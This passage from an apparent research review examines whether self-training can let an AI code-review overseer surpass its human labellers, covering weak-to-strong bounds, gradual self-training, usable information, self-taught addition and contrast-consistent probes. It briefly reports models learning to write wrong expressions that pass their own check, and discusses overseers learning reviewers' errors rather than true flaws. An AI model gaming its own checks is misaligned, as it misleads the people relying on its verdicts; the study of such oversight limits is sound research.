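Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple linear classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of the text. They treated paraphrases as neighbours and had language models write them. These are the results on the reviews that the rule labelled, with the student's error taken from the worst of five training runs:

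| True class | Teacher's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bounds, which come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, correctly separate the class where the student corrected its teacher from the class where it didn't. The rule could not label reviews with neither word, or with equally many of each. On these, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, so it had learned something about them that the rule could not provide.

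The student's representation is essential to this result. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out that a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then fit the teacher's labels perfectly, repeat every error, and have no basis for a verdict when neither word appears. The pretrained representation places a review that says "incredible" near other enthusiastic reviews, so a label on one can affect the verdict on the others. The gain therefore depends on both the unlabelled cases and the representation, and it would be hard to say how much comes from each.

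The test offers limited support for the patch overseer. It covers one dataset, and its heuristic for finding the worst-connected set of reviews can miss worse ones. More importantly, measuring c requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong. Developers could find this out for short patches, but they would have to hope that long patches are connected in a similar way.

### The disagreement bound

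Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simpler result for models that output a number, such as an estimate of how severe a flaw is. They measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their outputs. The student's error is then at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two:

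student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student ends up 0.12 away from the teacher's labels, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. Burns and colleagues found in their weak-to-strong experiments that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors, and this bound quantifies that relationship.

The proof is short. Write w for the teacher's output, s for the student's and t for the truth, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Then

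E(w − t)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − t)² + 2E(w − s)(s − t)

The left side is the teacher's error, and the first two terms on the right are the disagreement and the student's error. The bound follows if the last term is not negative. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student is the closest match to the teacher among all the functions it can learn, that the truth is one of those functions, and that any weighted average of two such functions is another. If the last term were negative, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the closest match.

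The averaging condition holds when developers freeze the representation and train only a final linear layer. The condition that the student can express the truth is less realistic. If the best function the student can learn still has an error of ε, Charikar and colleagues add a term proportional to √ε, along with terms for limited data that shrink as the sample grows. Because of the square root, even a small ε can matter. If the constant of proportionality were 1, an ε of 0.01 would add 0.1, cancelling most of the 0.12 gain in the example.

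Experiments on predicting properties of molecules tested the bound, with small, briefly pretrained models as teachers and a much larger one as the student. The gain was close to the disagreement, as predicted. On one of the three datasets, subtracting the disagreement from the best teacher's error gave 0.90, while the student's actual error was 1.07, so the additional terms were not negligible. The subtraction was still useful for choosing among eight students, since the one with the lowest difference also had the lowest true error.

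But disagreement with a teacher is a sign of improvement only if the student has the better representation. In simulations, Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had a model with a good representation teach one with a poor representation. The disagreement then matched the student's *loss* in accuracy. The same reversal happened without a swap when both models had little pretraining data, because the larger model had learned the worse representation. So developers can't tell whether their overseer has surpassed the reviewers from its disagreement with them alone.

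The disagreement bound supports learning from a different, weaker labeller, but it gives no reason to expect progress from further rounds of self-training. When a model retrains on its own labels with the same representation and learning algorithm, the closest match to the teacher is the teacher itself, so the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a penalty for inconsistency, which can push the student away from its earlier labels.

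*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If the functions the student can learn don't satisfy the averaging condition, combining k versions of the student gives a similar bound, with an extra error term that goes to zero as k grows.

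Even when the bound guarantees that the student has a lower loss than its teacher, the student can give more wrong verdicts, as the last row of the cluster table shows. Suppose there are three clusters of ten flawed patches each, and the teacher mislabels six patches in one cluster and none in the others. Score "flawed" as 1 and "sound" as 0. The teacher's squared error is 6/30 = 0.20. The student fits the average label in each cluster, so it outputs 0.4 for the bad cluster and 1 for the others. Its disagreement with the teacher is 0.08 and its squared error is 0.12, matching the bound exactly. But if the overseer calls a patch flawed only when the student's output is above 0.5, the student's verdicts are 67% accurate, compared with 80% for the teacher's.

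### Gradual self-training

So far the teacher has labelled the same kind of case that the student is judged on. The patch overseer, however, has to generalise from short patches to long ones. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies how a model can adapt to this kind of shift by self-training on intermediate cases in order.

Suppose a model places each patch on a line, with flawed patches at +2, sound ones at −2 and the boundary at 0. As patches get longer, both groups shift right by 1.5 at each stage. After one stage they are at +3.5 and −0.5, so the old boundary still labels them correctly. Retraining on these labels moves the boundary to the midpoint, 1.5. After the next stage the groups are at +5 and +1, and the new boundary still separates them. A model that skipped the middle stage would still have its boundary at 0 and would label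 every patch flawed. Retraining on those labels could not help, because both groups would have the same label.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step of the procedure as

h_t = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x))

where the sum runs over the unlabelled cases of stage t, and the previous classifier, h_{t−1}, supplies their pseudo-labels.

Kumar and colleagues tried this on two sets of images. The first was portraits of American high-school seniors, to be sorted by gender. They trained a small neural network on labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on photographs from 1969 to 1973. They also gave it 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between. The second set was handwritten digits, where the labelled images were rotated by at most 5 degrees and the test images by 55 to 60 degrees.

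| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training stage by stage | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two rows use the same unlabelled images, so most of the gain on the digits comes from the order. The designers supply this order as an additional input, using the dates of the photographs or the angles of the digits. The patch overseer's developers could get a similar order just by sorting patches by length.

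The digits are also the best evidence so far that self-training can add judgement in sense 3. The network was first trained on nearly upright digits and misclassified most of the steeply rotated ones. Self-training on unlabelled images then enabled it to classify nearly nine in ten of them correctly. This is hard to describe as eliciting knowledge from pretraining, since the first round of training gave a small network little opportunity to learn about rotated digits.

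Two experiments indicate what makes the stages work. In the first, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures of nearly upright and steeply rotated digits, raising the share of steeply rotated ones a little at each stage. The mixture changed gradually, but no stage contained digits at an intermediate angle, and accuracy was only 33.5%. Adding a growing number of 200-file patches to a pool of short ones would therefore probably not help the overseer. The overseer would need patches of 5, 10 and 50 files, and the representation would have to place each length close to the one before.

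They also tried training without regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training labels too closely. Accuracy in a comparable run fell from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits. A large gap remained even with 20,000 images per stage, although regularisation ordinarily matters less as the training set grows. As in the textbook loop, a model that already fits its pseudo-labels changes only if something else in the training makes it change. Replacing yes-or-no pseudo-labels with probabilities similarly reduced accuracy, because the model already matches its own probabilities exactly.

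The guarantee that Kumar and colleagues prove becomes weak after a few stages. Let ρ be the furthest that any case moves between stages and m the margin that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the cases. If ρ is less than m, and the starting classifier has a loss of α₀, then with unlimited unlabelled data

loss after T stages ≤ β^(T+1) · α₀, where β = 2/(1 − ρ/m)

The loss here is never lower than the error rate. If cases move by a fifth of the margin at each stage, β is 2.5. A classifier that starts with a loss of 0.1% is then guaranteed a loss of at most 0.6% after one stage, 3.9% after three and 24% after five. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because β never falls below 2 and a longer chain of steps multiplies the bound by β more times. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the actual loss grows exponentially, roughly doubling every two stages until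 it reaches one half.

The bound stays at zero if the classes are perfectly separable and the starting classifier makes no errors. Under the stronger assumptions that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud and data is unlimited, a good starting classifier stays optimal at every stage. The experiments fall between these results. A developer can't tell from theory alone how far along such a chain an overseer remains reliable, and nobody can check the later stages.

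The proof also assumes that the share of each class stays the same. Long patches probably contain flaws more often than short ones, so the overseer would violate this assumption from the start.

### When the structure does not track the concept

All these results assume that the arrangement of the unlabelled cases reflects the intended concept. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) compared how many labels a learner needs when it is given the distribution of the cases and when it isn't. They concluded that the distribution gives no better guarantee without very strong assumptions about how it relates to the labels. For simple concepts on a line, such as "everything above some threshold", they proved that having a smooth distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that something similar holds in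 general.

The result compares guarantees that must hold for every possible labelling, including ones that ignore the structure of the cases. But Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, show that learners with unlabelled cases do significantly better than learners without them on large classes of problems. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* also argues against the view that the saving is marginal unless we assume a link between the concept and the distribution. Whether unlabelled cases help with a particular concept has to be tested.

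Ben-David and colleagues warn that placing the boundary where there are few cases can fail even if each class forms a single group with one peak. Many methods do this because they assume that classes form separate groups. Suppose the flawed and sound patches form two bell curves so close together that they merge into one hump. The best boundary is in the middle, where cases are most common. A method that places the boundary in a sparse region will move it to one side and put most of both groups in the same class.

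Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed a more general test, based on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explains the reasoning. If the features cause the label, one process determines the distribution of the features and another determines the label from them. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, these processes share no information. The distribution of the features therefore contains no information about how to label them, and unlabelled cases should not help. If the label causes the features, their distribution depends on the label, so unlabelled cases can contain information about it.

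Handwritten digits are of the favourable type because the digit someone means to write determines the shape on the page. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) connects this causal direction with the assumptions behind older methods such as co-training, in which two models learn from different features of the same case. The proof that co-training works requires those features to be independent once the label is known, as we would expect if the label causes both.

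The patch overseer is harder to classify. Whether a patch has a flaw follows from its code and the rules of the programming language, which suggests that the features determine the label. In that case, even a million unlabelled patches would show how people write code but not what counts as a flaw. But a programmer's misunderstanding may cause a flaw and leave other traces, such as an odd variable name or a missing test. Unlabelled patches could then help a model connect those traces, though it might learn a concept closer to "the author was confused" than to "this patch has a flaw".

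The proofs hold for any concept that meets their conditions, whether or not it is the intended one. If patches that look flawed to a reviewer form tight groups, while patches with real flaws are scattered among sound ones, expansion will correct the labels towards what reviewers would say. Gradual self-training will likewise follow whichever concept keeps a clear gap between its classes from one stage to the next. The results therefore strongly support sense 1, and the rotated digits give some support to sense 3. The results support sense 2 only when the intended concept fits the structure of the cases better than competing concepts do.

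### Whether human errors are scattered or systematic

For a model that learns from people, the result in the cluster table depends on whether people's errors on hard cases are scattered among correct labels or cover whole groups of similar cases. Both surely happen. A tired reviewer misses a flaw in one patch and catches the same flaw in the next. But if nobody can follow data through forty files, reviewers will miss nearly every flaw that can only be found that way. We should expect more errors from shared limits like this as cases get harder, and similar cases cannot correct them.

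Asking several reviewers to label the same patches gives partial evidence about whether their errors are scattered or shared. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of patches. If they make the same errors, they agree on 100%, as two perfect reviewers would. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that many errors are scattered and that a student could remove them. Close agreement could mean either that the reviewers are right or that they make the same errors.

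Whether errors are scattered also depends on the student. A model that doesn't represent data flow might treat the forty-file flaws as unrelated mistakes, spread among patches that reviewers labelled correctly. A more capable model may represent them as a group, and can then learn to label patches in that group "sound". Better representations reduce the error ε in Charikar and colleagues' bound, but they can also make a teacher's systematic errors easier to copy.

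In practice, the two kinds of error will probably be mixed. Suppose reviewers mislabel 20% of the long patches, with 12 percentage points scattered thinly and 8 in clusters that they get entirely wrong. A student that labels each cluster uniformly corrects all the scattered errors and reaches 92% accuracy, compared with the reviewers' 80%. The student is right every time it disagrees with the reviewers, so a search through the disagreements would never find the remaining errors, which it shares with them.

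## The case that computation makes new verdicts reachable

The data processing inequality measures information as if for an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know everything that the seeds, the representation and the unlabelled cases imply. A real model has worked out only a small part of those implications. Proponents argue that a bootstrapping loop can therefore add judgement by working out more of them and storing the results in the model's weights.

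### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They ask how well a limited class of predictors, V, can predict Y with and without seeing X. V might contain all linear classifiers, for example, or all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor f gives a probability for every possible value of Y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the average log loss of the best predictor in the class:

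H_V(Y | X) = the lowest value of E[−log f[x](y)] for any f in V

Usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty, where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. With a smaller class it can be much lower.

Suppose one file in a patch sends a time in seconds or milliseconds, and another file expects seconds or milliseconds. All four combinations are equally common, and the patch is flawed when the units differ. The two files together determine the label, so they share 1 bit of mutual information with it. Let V contain only classifiers that give each file's unit a fixed weight and add the weights. These can't express "the units differ", because the effect of one file's unit depends on the other's. The best they can do is predict a 50% chance of a flaw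 every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. If someone first computes whether the units match and supplies the result as a feature, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information hasn't changed.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully says that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap inside a model, where a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of information about it, but little that is usable.

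Xu and colleagues prove that X carries no usable information about Y if the two are independent. This limit matters for sense 2, determining which concept the designers meant. In the two-concept example, the 200 seed labels are independent of the designers' choice of concept, and so is anything a model computes from them.

More generally, if V includes the predictor that always gives the base rate, usable information can rise as far as the mutual information but no further. H_V(Y | ∅) is then the ordinary entropy of Y. H_V(Y | X) can't be lower than the ordinary conditional entropy, because no predictor can beat the true probabilities on average.

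### Epiplexity

Calculating usable information requires choosing the label Y in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no particular task. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data X.

Their definition compares programs P that can assign a probability to the data within a time limit T. Each program has a cost in bits, which is its own length |P| plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities:

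|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Let P* be the program with the lowest total. The epiplexity S_T is the length of P*, and it measures the size of the best explanation the observer can run. The time-bounded entropy H_T is the length of the data when encoded with P*, and it measures what the observer can't predict.

A version of the definition for labels shows how both depend on the observer. Suppose 10,000 patches are labelled "flawed" or "sound", half of them each way, and only two programs are available:

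| Program | Length | Bits to encode the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every patch a 50% chance of a flaw | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Trace data between the files | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

An observer without enough time to trace data has to use the 50% program, so the labels have an epiplexity of 100 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 10,000 bits. For an observer with enough time, the same labels have an epiplexity of 3,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 2,000 bits. More computation lets the observer find structure in most of what looked like noise.

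Shannon entropy doesn't limit the observer's computing time, so it can be a poor guide to what a real observer can predict. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The string's Shannon entropy is only k bits, because the key determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits for any observer whose running time is polynomial in the length of the key. The epiplexity stays close to a small constant, so the string looks to such an observer like noise with nothing to learn.

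Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would exaggerate how much it had learned. They use two other estimates:

- **The prequential estimate** adds up, over all training examples, how much worse the network predicted each example when it first saw it than it does at the end. This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The area is small for noise, where the loss never falls, and for simple patterns, where it falls at once.
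- **The requential estimate** trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up how far apart their predictions are at each step. It is more rigorous but usually two to ten times slower.

The prequential estimate is typically several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

Finzi and colleagues apply these ideas to an apparent paradox. In Shannon's theory, a deterministic process cannot increase the information in its input, yet people learn new mathematics by reasoning from axioms. They tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

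| Rule | What the language models learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The full pattern, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more, as training continued | Medium | High |

The three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. Running a process for longer can therefore produce learnable structure or only noise.

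Finzi and colleagues' main example of useful computation is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the training algorithm can be described briefly, so in Shannon's sense the trained network contains little information beyond that description. But its weights take up megabytes, and it plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues conclude that, for an observer with limited computing power, a description of AlphaZero differs from the result of running it for thousands of hours.

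This is strong evidence for sense 3, gaining an ability that the model lacked. It is weaker evidence about label bootstrapping, because the rules of chess determine who won each game, and no such rules score a patch across hundreds of files. Zenil and colleagues point out that self-play differs from a closed loop because the result of a game doesn't depend on the model's own evaluation.

Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to a given task. Suppose someone relabels the 10,000 patches by whether a reviewer would object. A 3,000-bit program that predicts reviewers' objections could give the same epiplexity and entropy as the program that traces data. A high value would show that the overseer had a lot to learn from the labels, but not which concept it was learning.

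### A model that taught itself to add

AlphaZero searches through possible moves to find better ones than its network would pick without searching, then trains the network to pick those moves directly. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, tried the same with a language model, using step-by-step reasoning in place of the search. Their method is close to label bootstrapping because people supply labels for short sums and the model then labels longer ones for itself.

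The experiment used ByT5, a small language model with 582 million parameters that reads text one character at a time. Before training, it got only 4% of single-digit sums right. A script generated correct training examples with up to six digits, in two formats. In the fast format, the model gives the answer immediately. In the slow format, it does one step of the school method, which is to add the last digits, write down the result and state the shorter sum that remains. After this training, the model's slow steps were almost perfect on seven-digit sums, but its fast answers were still poor.

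From then on, the model made its own training examples for each new length:

1. It writes slow steps for the new sums, which become slow training examples.
2. To label a sum for fast training, it shortens the sum by one digit and guesses the answer to what remains. It repeats this until it has five answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. It solves both a + b and b + a, and discards them if the answers differ.
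4. It trains on the remaining examples, mixed with shorter sums so that it doesn't forget them.
5. It moves on to the next length once it gets at least 75% of fast answers and all slow steps right on 128 held-out problems of each kind.

Guessing early in step 2 limits how far a mistake can spread. If each slow step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 28 steps is entirely right only 75% of the time. A guess made after one slow step depends only on that step and the model's existing ability to answer shorter sums.

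The loop worked for every length up to 28 digits and failed at 29. The final model gave these fast answers, tested on 100 sums at a time:

| Digits | 1–29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98–100% | 88% | 79% | 52% | 26% | 2% | 0% |

A model with 300 million parameters needed correct examples with up to eight digits and reached 24 digits. In another run, the larger model started from correct examples with up to five digits and reached 21.

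This is a gain in sense 3, because the model could not previously answer such sums immediately. The loop probably improved the slow method too. A copy of the model that learned all the short sums together, rather than length by length, used the slow method perfectly only up to nine digits. So later rounds seem to have relied on a skill that earlier rounds had extended.

The main danger is that wrong pseudo-labels accumulate from one length to the next, which Zhang and Parkes call *error avalanching*. Labels from fast answers alone had very high error rates at each new length. Slow steps produced fewer errors, and combining them with majority votes and comparing a + b with b + a reduced errors further. The checks delayed the build-up of errors for 22 rounds but did not prevent it.

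The model achieved this with short sums plus the school method, the rule that order doesn't matter in addition, and the sequence of lengths, all of which people supplied. Zhang and Parkes say the model had no external check on its answers during self-training. But if they scored the held-out problems in step 5 against true answers, the loop received some outside information about when to move on.

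The experiment is early and used a small model on a single task that a calculator can do. Zhang and Parkes suggested that a large enough model might not need the supervised phase. Martin and Roger's 2026 loop, described earlier, supports this, since it improved without human labels. However, it relabelled the same dataset each time, so it doesn't show that a model can keep moving on to harder cases as the addition model did.

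### Rewarding answers that the model can check

Computation can also help when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 2, 6 and 4 can reach 52 with (25 × 2) + 6 − 4. Finding this expression takes some search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic.

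They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote an expression, then was prompted to judge whether it was correct, and its yes-or-no verdict was the reward. He et al. class this as an external reward because it relies on a checking procedure. But the same model did the checking, so this was still self-training, and no new information entered the loop.

Both models solved more of the 1,000 test puzzles than copies trained with a confidence-based reward. Neither model's training curve showed the rise and collapse seen earlier with confidence and majority rewards. With self-checking, the verdicts became less accurate until about step 200, as the model learned to write wrong expressions that passed its own check. Accuracy then recovered and settled at just over 50% or somewhat higher. The share of correct expressions rose throughout training.

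Accuracy slightly above 50% sounds poor for a yes-or-no verdict, but the reward only has to favour right answers on average. Suppose the check accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 40% of answers are right, the check's verdicts are correct 60% of the time. In the formula for majority rewards, replace the reward with these averages of 0.9 and 0.6. With β = 1, each round then multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(0.3), or 1.35:

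| Reward | Right answer at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Imperfect check | 40% | 47% | 55% |

With the check, the right answer can overtake a more common wrong one, because an answer's reward doesn't depend on how common it is. But if the check accepted a wrong answer every time, training would favour that answer over the right one. Something like this probably caused the dip at step 200.

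The recovery may not carry over to other tasks, and He and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of the two checking prompts they tried. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

For the patch overseer, checking a verdict is easier than finding it only when the verdict is "flawed". The overseer can support that verdict with an input that makes the program misbehave, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. It can't support "sound" in the same way, because that would require showing that no possible input makes the program misbehave. Confirming a flaw also depends on knowing what counts as misbehaving, which the target number settles in Countdown.

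### Accessible and available information

Zenil and colleagues accept that computation can make information usable, but distinguish what a learner can access from what its evidence contains. Let M be the unknown mechanism behind some observations D, and let B be background knowledge. They define accessible information as the most that any procedure with computing budget b can find out about M from D and B:

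I_b^acc(M; D, B) ≤ I(M; D, B)

A larger budget never reduces the left side, but no budget can raise it above the right side.

Suppose a patch has n = 1,024 functions and exactly one contains a flaw, which is easy to recognise once the overseer reads that function. If all are equally likely and the overseer reads b of them, it learns on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits about the flaw's location. That is 0 bits before it starts, 5.5 bits after half the functions and 10 bits after all of them. The patch contains all 10 bits throughout, so the extra reading changes only how much of this information the overseer has.

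Zenil and colleagues list four reasons why a learner might fail to find the right mechanism:

- **Representation:** it has no concise way to express the mechanism.
- **Budget:** the mechanism is too long or too slow for the available computation.
- **Identification:** several mechanisms that it can reach all fit the evidence.
- **Search or verification:** it could reach the mechanism but fails to find it, or tests it badly.

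More computation fixes a budget failure and often helps with search, but it can't fix an identification failure. The dispute about sense 2 is therefore mostly about whether the overseer faces a budget failure or an identification failure.

In one of their experiments, the evidence stayed fixed while the amount of search increased. They built a library of 11,250 rules that generate sequences of zeros and ones, and chose 48 whose first 16 digits were ambiguous. Several methods then predicted the next 64 digits from those 16. A small neural network was right 54% of the time, close to chance. Averaging the predictions of every rule in the library that fitted the 16 digits was right 75% of the time. This gain came from search alone, as proponents would expect.

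But the 16 digits were often not enough to identify the rule that had produced them. The methods that searched the library found the exact rule in only 10% to 38% of cases. Giving more weight to rules with short descriptions did worse than treating all fitting rules equally, at 65% accuracy. So preferring simpler rules doesn't always help, at least on sequences chosen to be ambiguous.

Zenil and colleagues then compared three loops that started from eight digits and gained more evidence over 14 rounds:

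| Evidence added in each round | Accuracy on later digits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| The true digit at a random position | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| The true digit where the candidate rules disagreed most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

Every loop stayed fully consistent with the evidence it had accepted, so consistency did not distinguish the loop that learned nothing from the two that learned something. But the closed loop's failure follows almost directly from its design, because a rule's own predictions can't contradict it. Unlike the addition model, the loop also had no slower, more accurate process to learn from. The experiment illustrates the sceptics' argument well but doesn't test the proponents' best case.

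In the most successful loop, computing where the candidates disagreed reduced the average number of rounds needed to find the rule from 7.3 to 5.0, although the true digits still had to come from outside.

### Long sums and long patches

Both sides can explain the addition experiment. The six-digit examples are consistent with more than one rule for longer sums. For example, they fit the rule "add normally, but drop any carry into the eighth column", because sums of six-digit numbers never reach that column. This rule also passes the check that a + b equals b + a, because dropping a carry doesn't depend on the order of the numbers.

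The rival rule is less likely than ordinary addition because it needs an extra clause. If a learner halves a rule's weight for every extra bit in its description, and the clause takes 20 bits, the rival starts about a million times less likely. Even with a much weaker preference for simple rules, the seeds effectively determine the answer to every 29-digit sum. The model lacks only the ability to work out that answer, which is a budget failure.

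The patch overseer's two concepts are harder to separate. "Has a flaw" and "looks flawed to a reviewer" agree on all 200 seeds, and neither is just the other with an odd exception added. "Has a flaw" can be defined briefly as "some input makes this program misbehave", but a model trained on many code reviews may need few extra bits to imitate a reviewer, so which concept is simpler depends on the representation. More computation would help the overseer apply whichever concept it had learned, but would not show which one the designers meant.

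Computation could help with sense 2 in one way. Suppose one of the seed patches looks fine but crashes when run, and the reviewers marked it "flawed" because they had run it. The concepts "has a flaw" and "looks flawed to a reviewer" give different verdicts on this patch, so its label is evidence about which one the designers meant. An overseer that can't follow the program might treat the label as a mistake. Once it can follow the program, it has reason to conclude that only "has a flaw" explains the label. If the label is 95% reliable, the odds in favour of "has a flaw" should then rise by a factor of 19, without anyone labelling another patch.

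Computation can therefore deliver sense 1 and, as the addition experiment shows, sense 3. It can deliver sense 2 only if the inputs already contain evidence that separates the concepts and the model is capable enough to use it.

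## Which concept is amplified when the intended one is not the most salient

When the inputs don't distinguish the intended concept from a rival, the model must still use one of them. Proponents expect it to use the intended concept, because predicting text requires concepts such as truth and correctness, which follow logical rules that few other concepts do. Sceptics expect it to use the most salient concept, which might be someone's opinion or a political slant. Researchers have tested these predictions by adding a second concept to the data and checking which one the verdicts match.

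### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made the proponents' case in an especially pure form. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels and ignores the model's own answers. It works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
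2. Record the model's internal activations at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes from the final word itself.
4. Train a linear probe on the activations to give each text a probability p of being true.

For each question, the probe's loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

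The first term penalises the probe when the probabilities of the two answers don't add up to 1. The second penalises it when neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS tests an assumption that many label-bootstrapping loops share, that consistency leads to the intended concept. It is not label bootstrapping itself, because the probe never trains on its own predictions. On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. A probe trained only on product reviews did about as well on the other tasks, which suggests that the models represent truth similarly across subjects.

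Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Since h is always 0 or 1, the loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

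Zero is the lowest possible loss, so "has an even number of letters" scores as well as "the answer is yes". A second theorem covers real probes, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. For any probe, replacing the output p with 1 − p on every question where the probe's verdict differs from h makes all its verdicts match h. This doesn't change the loss, provided the loss is slightly corrected to treat confident "true" and confident "false" outputs alike.

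The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, which is chance level. From many of its 50 random starting points, it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead.

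Two simpler methods, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), also sorted the reviews by the word. PCA classifies cases along the direction in which their activations vary most. Neither method checks for consistency, yet CCS and PCA generally classified cases similarly, so the consistency rule may have contributed little to the original success of CCS.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, again randomly positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the patch overseer's problem, where the rival concept is what a reviewer would think. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

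In another version, Alice was an anti-capitalist, and worked examples showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Although the prompt didn't state her answer for the new text, almost half of the CCS probes predicted that she would be wrong about companies, while PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

Probes on a model trained to follow instructions found the intended concept more reliably. They classified topics correctly despite Alice's anti-capitalist views, and their output matched her opinions about film reviews only when the prompt repeated those opinions several times. Training with human feedback or instructions may therefore make the intended concept easier to find, although that training is itself a source of human guidance.

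The prompt affected the probes' accuracy even when nobody added a rival concept. On questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid myths. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to an irrelevant detail. That seems too harsh, because the instruction indicates that the designers want the truth rather than common beliefs.

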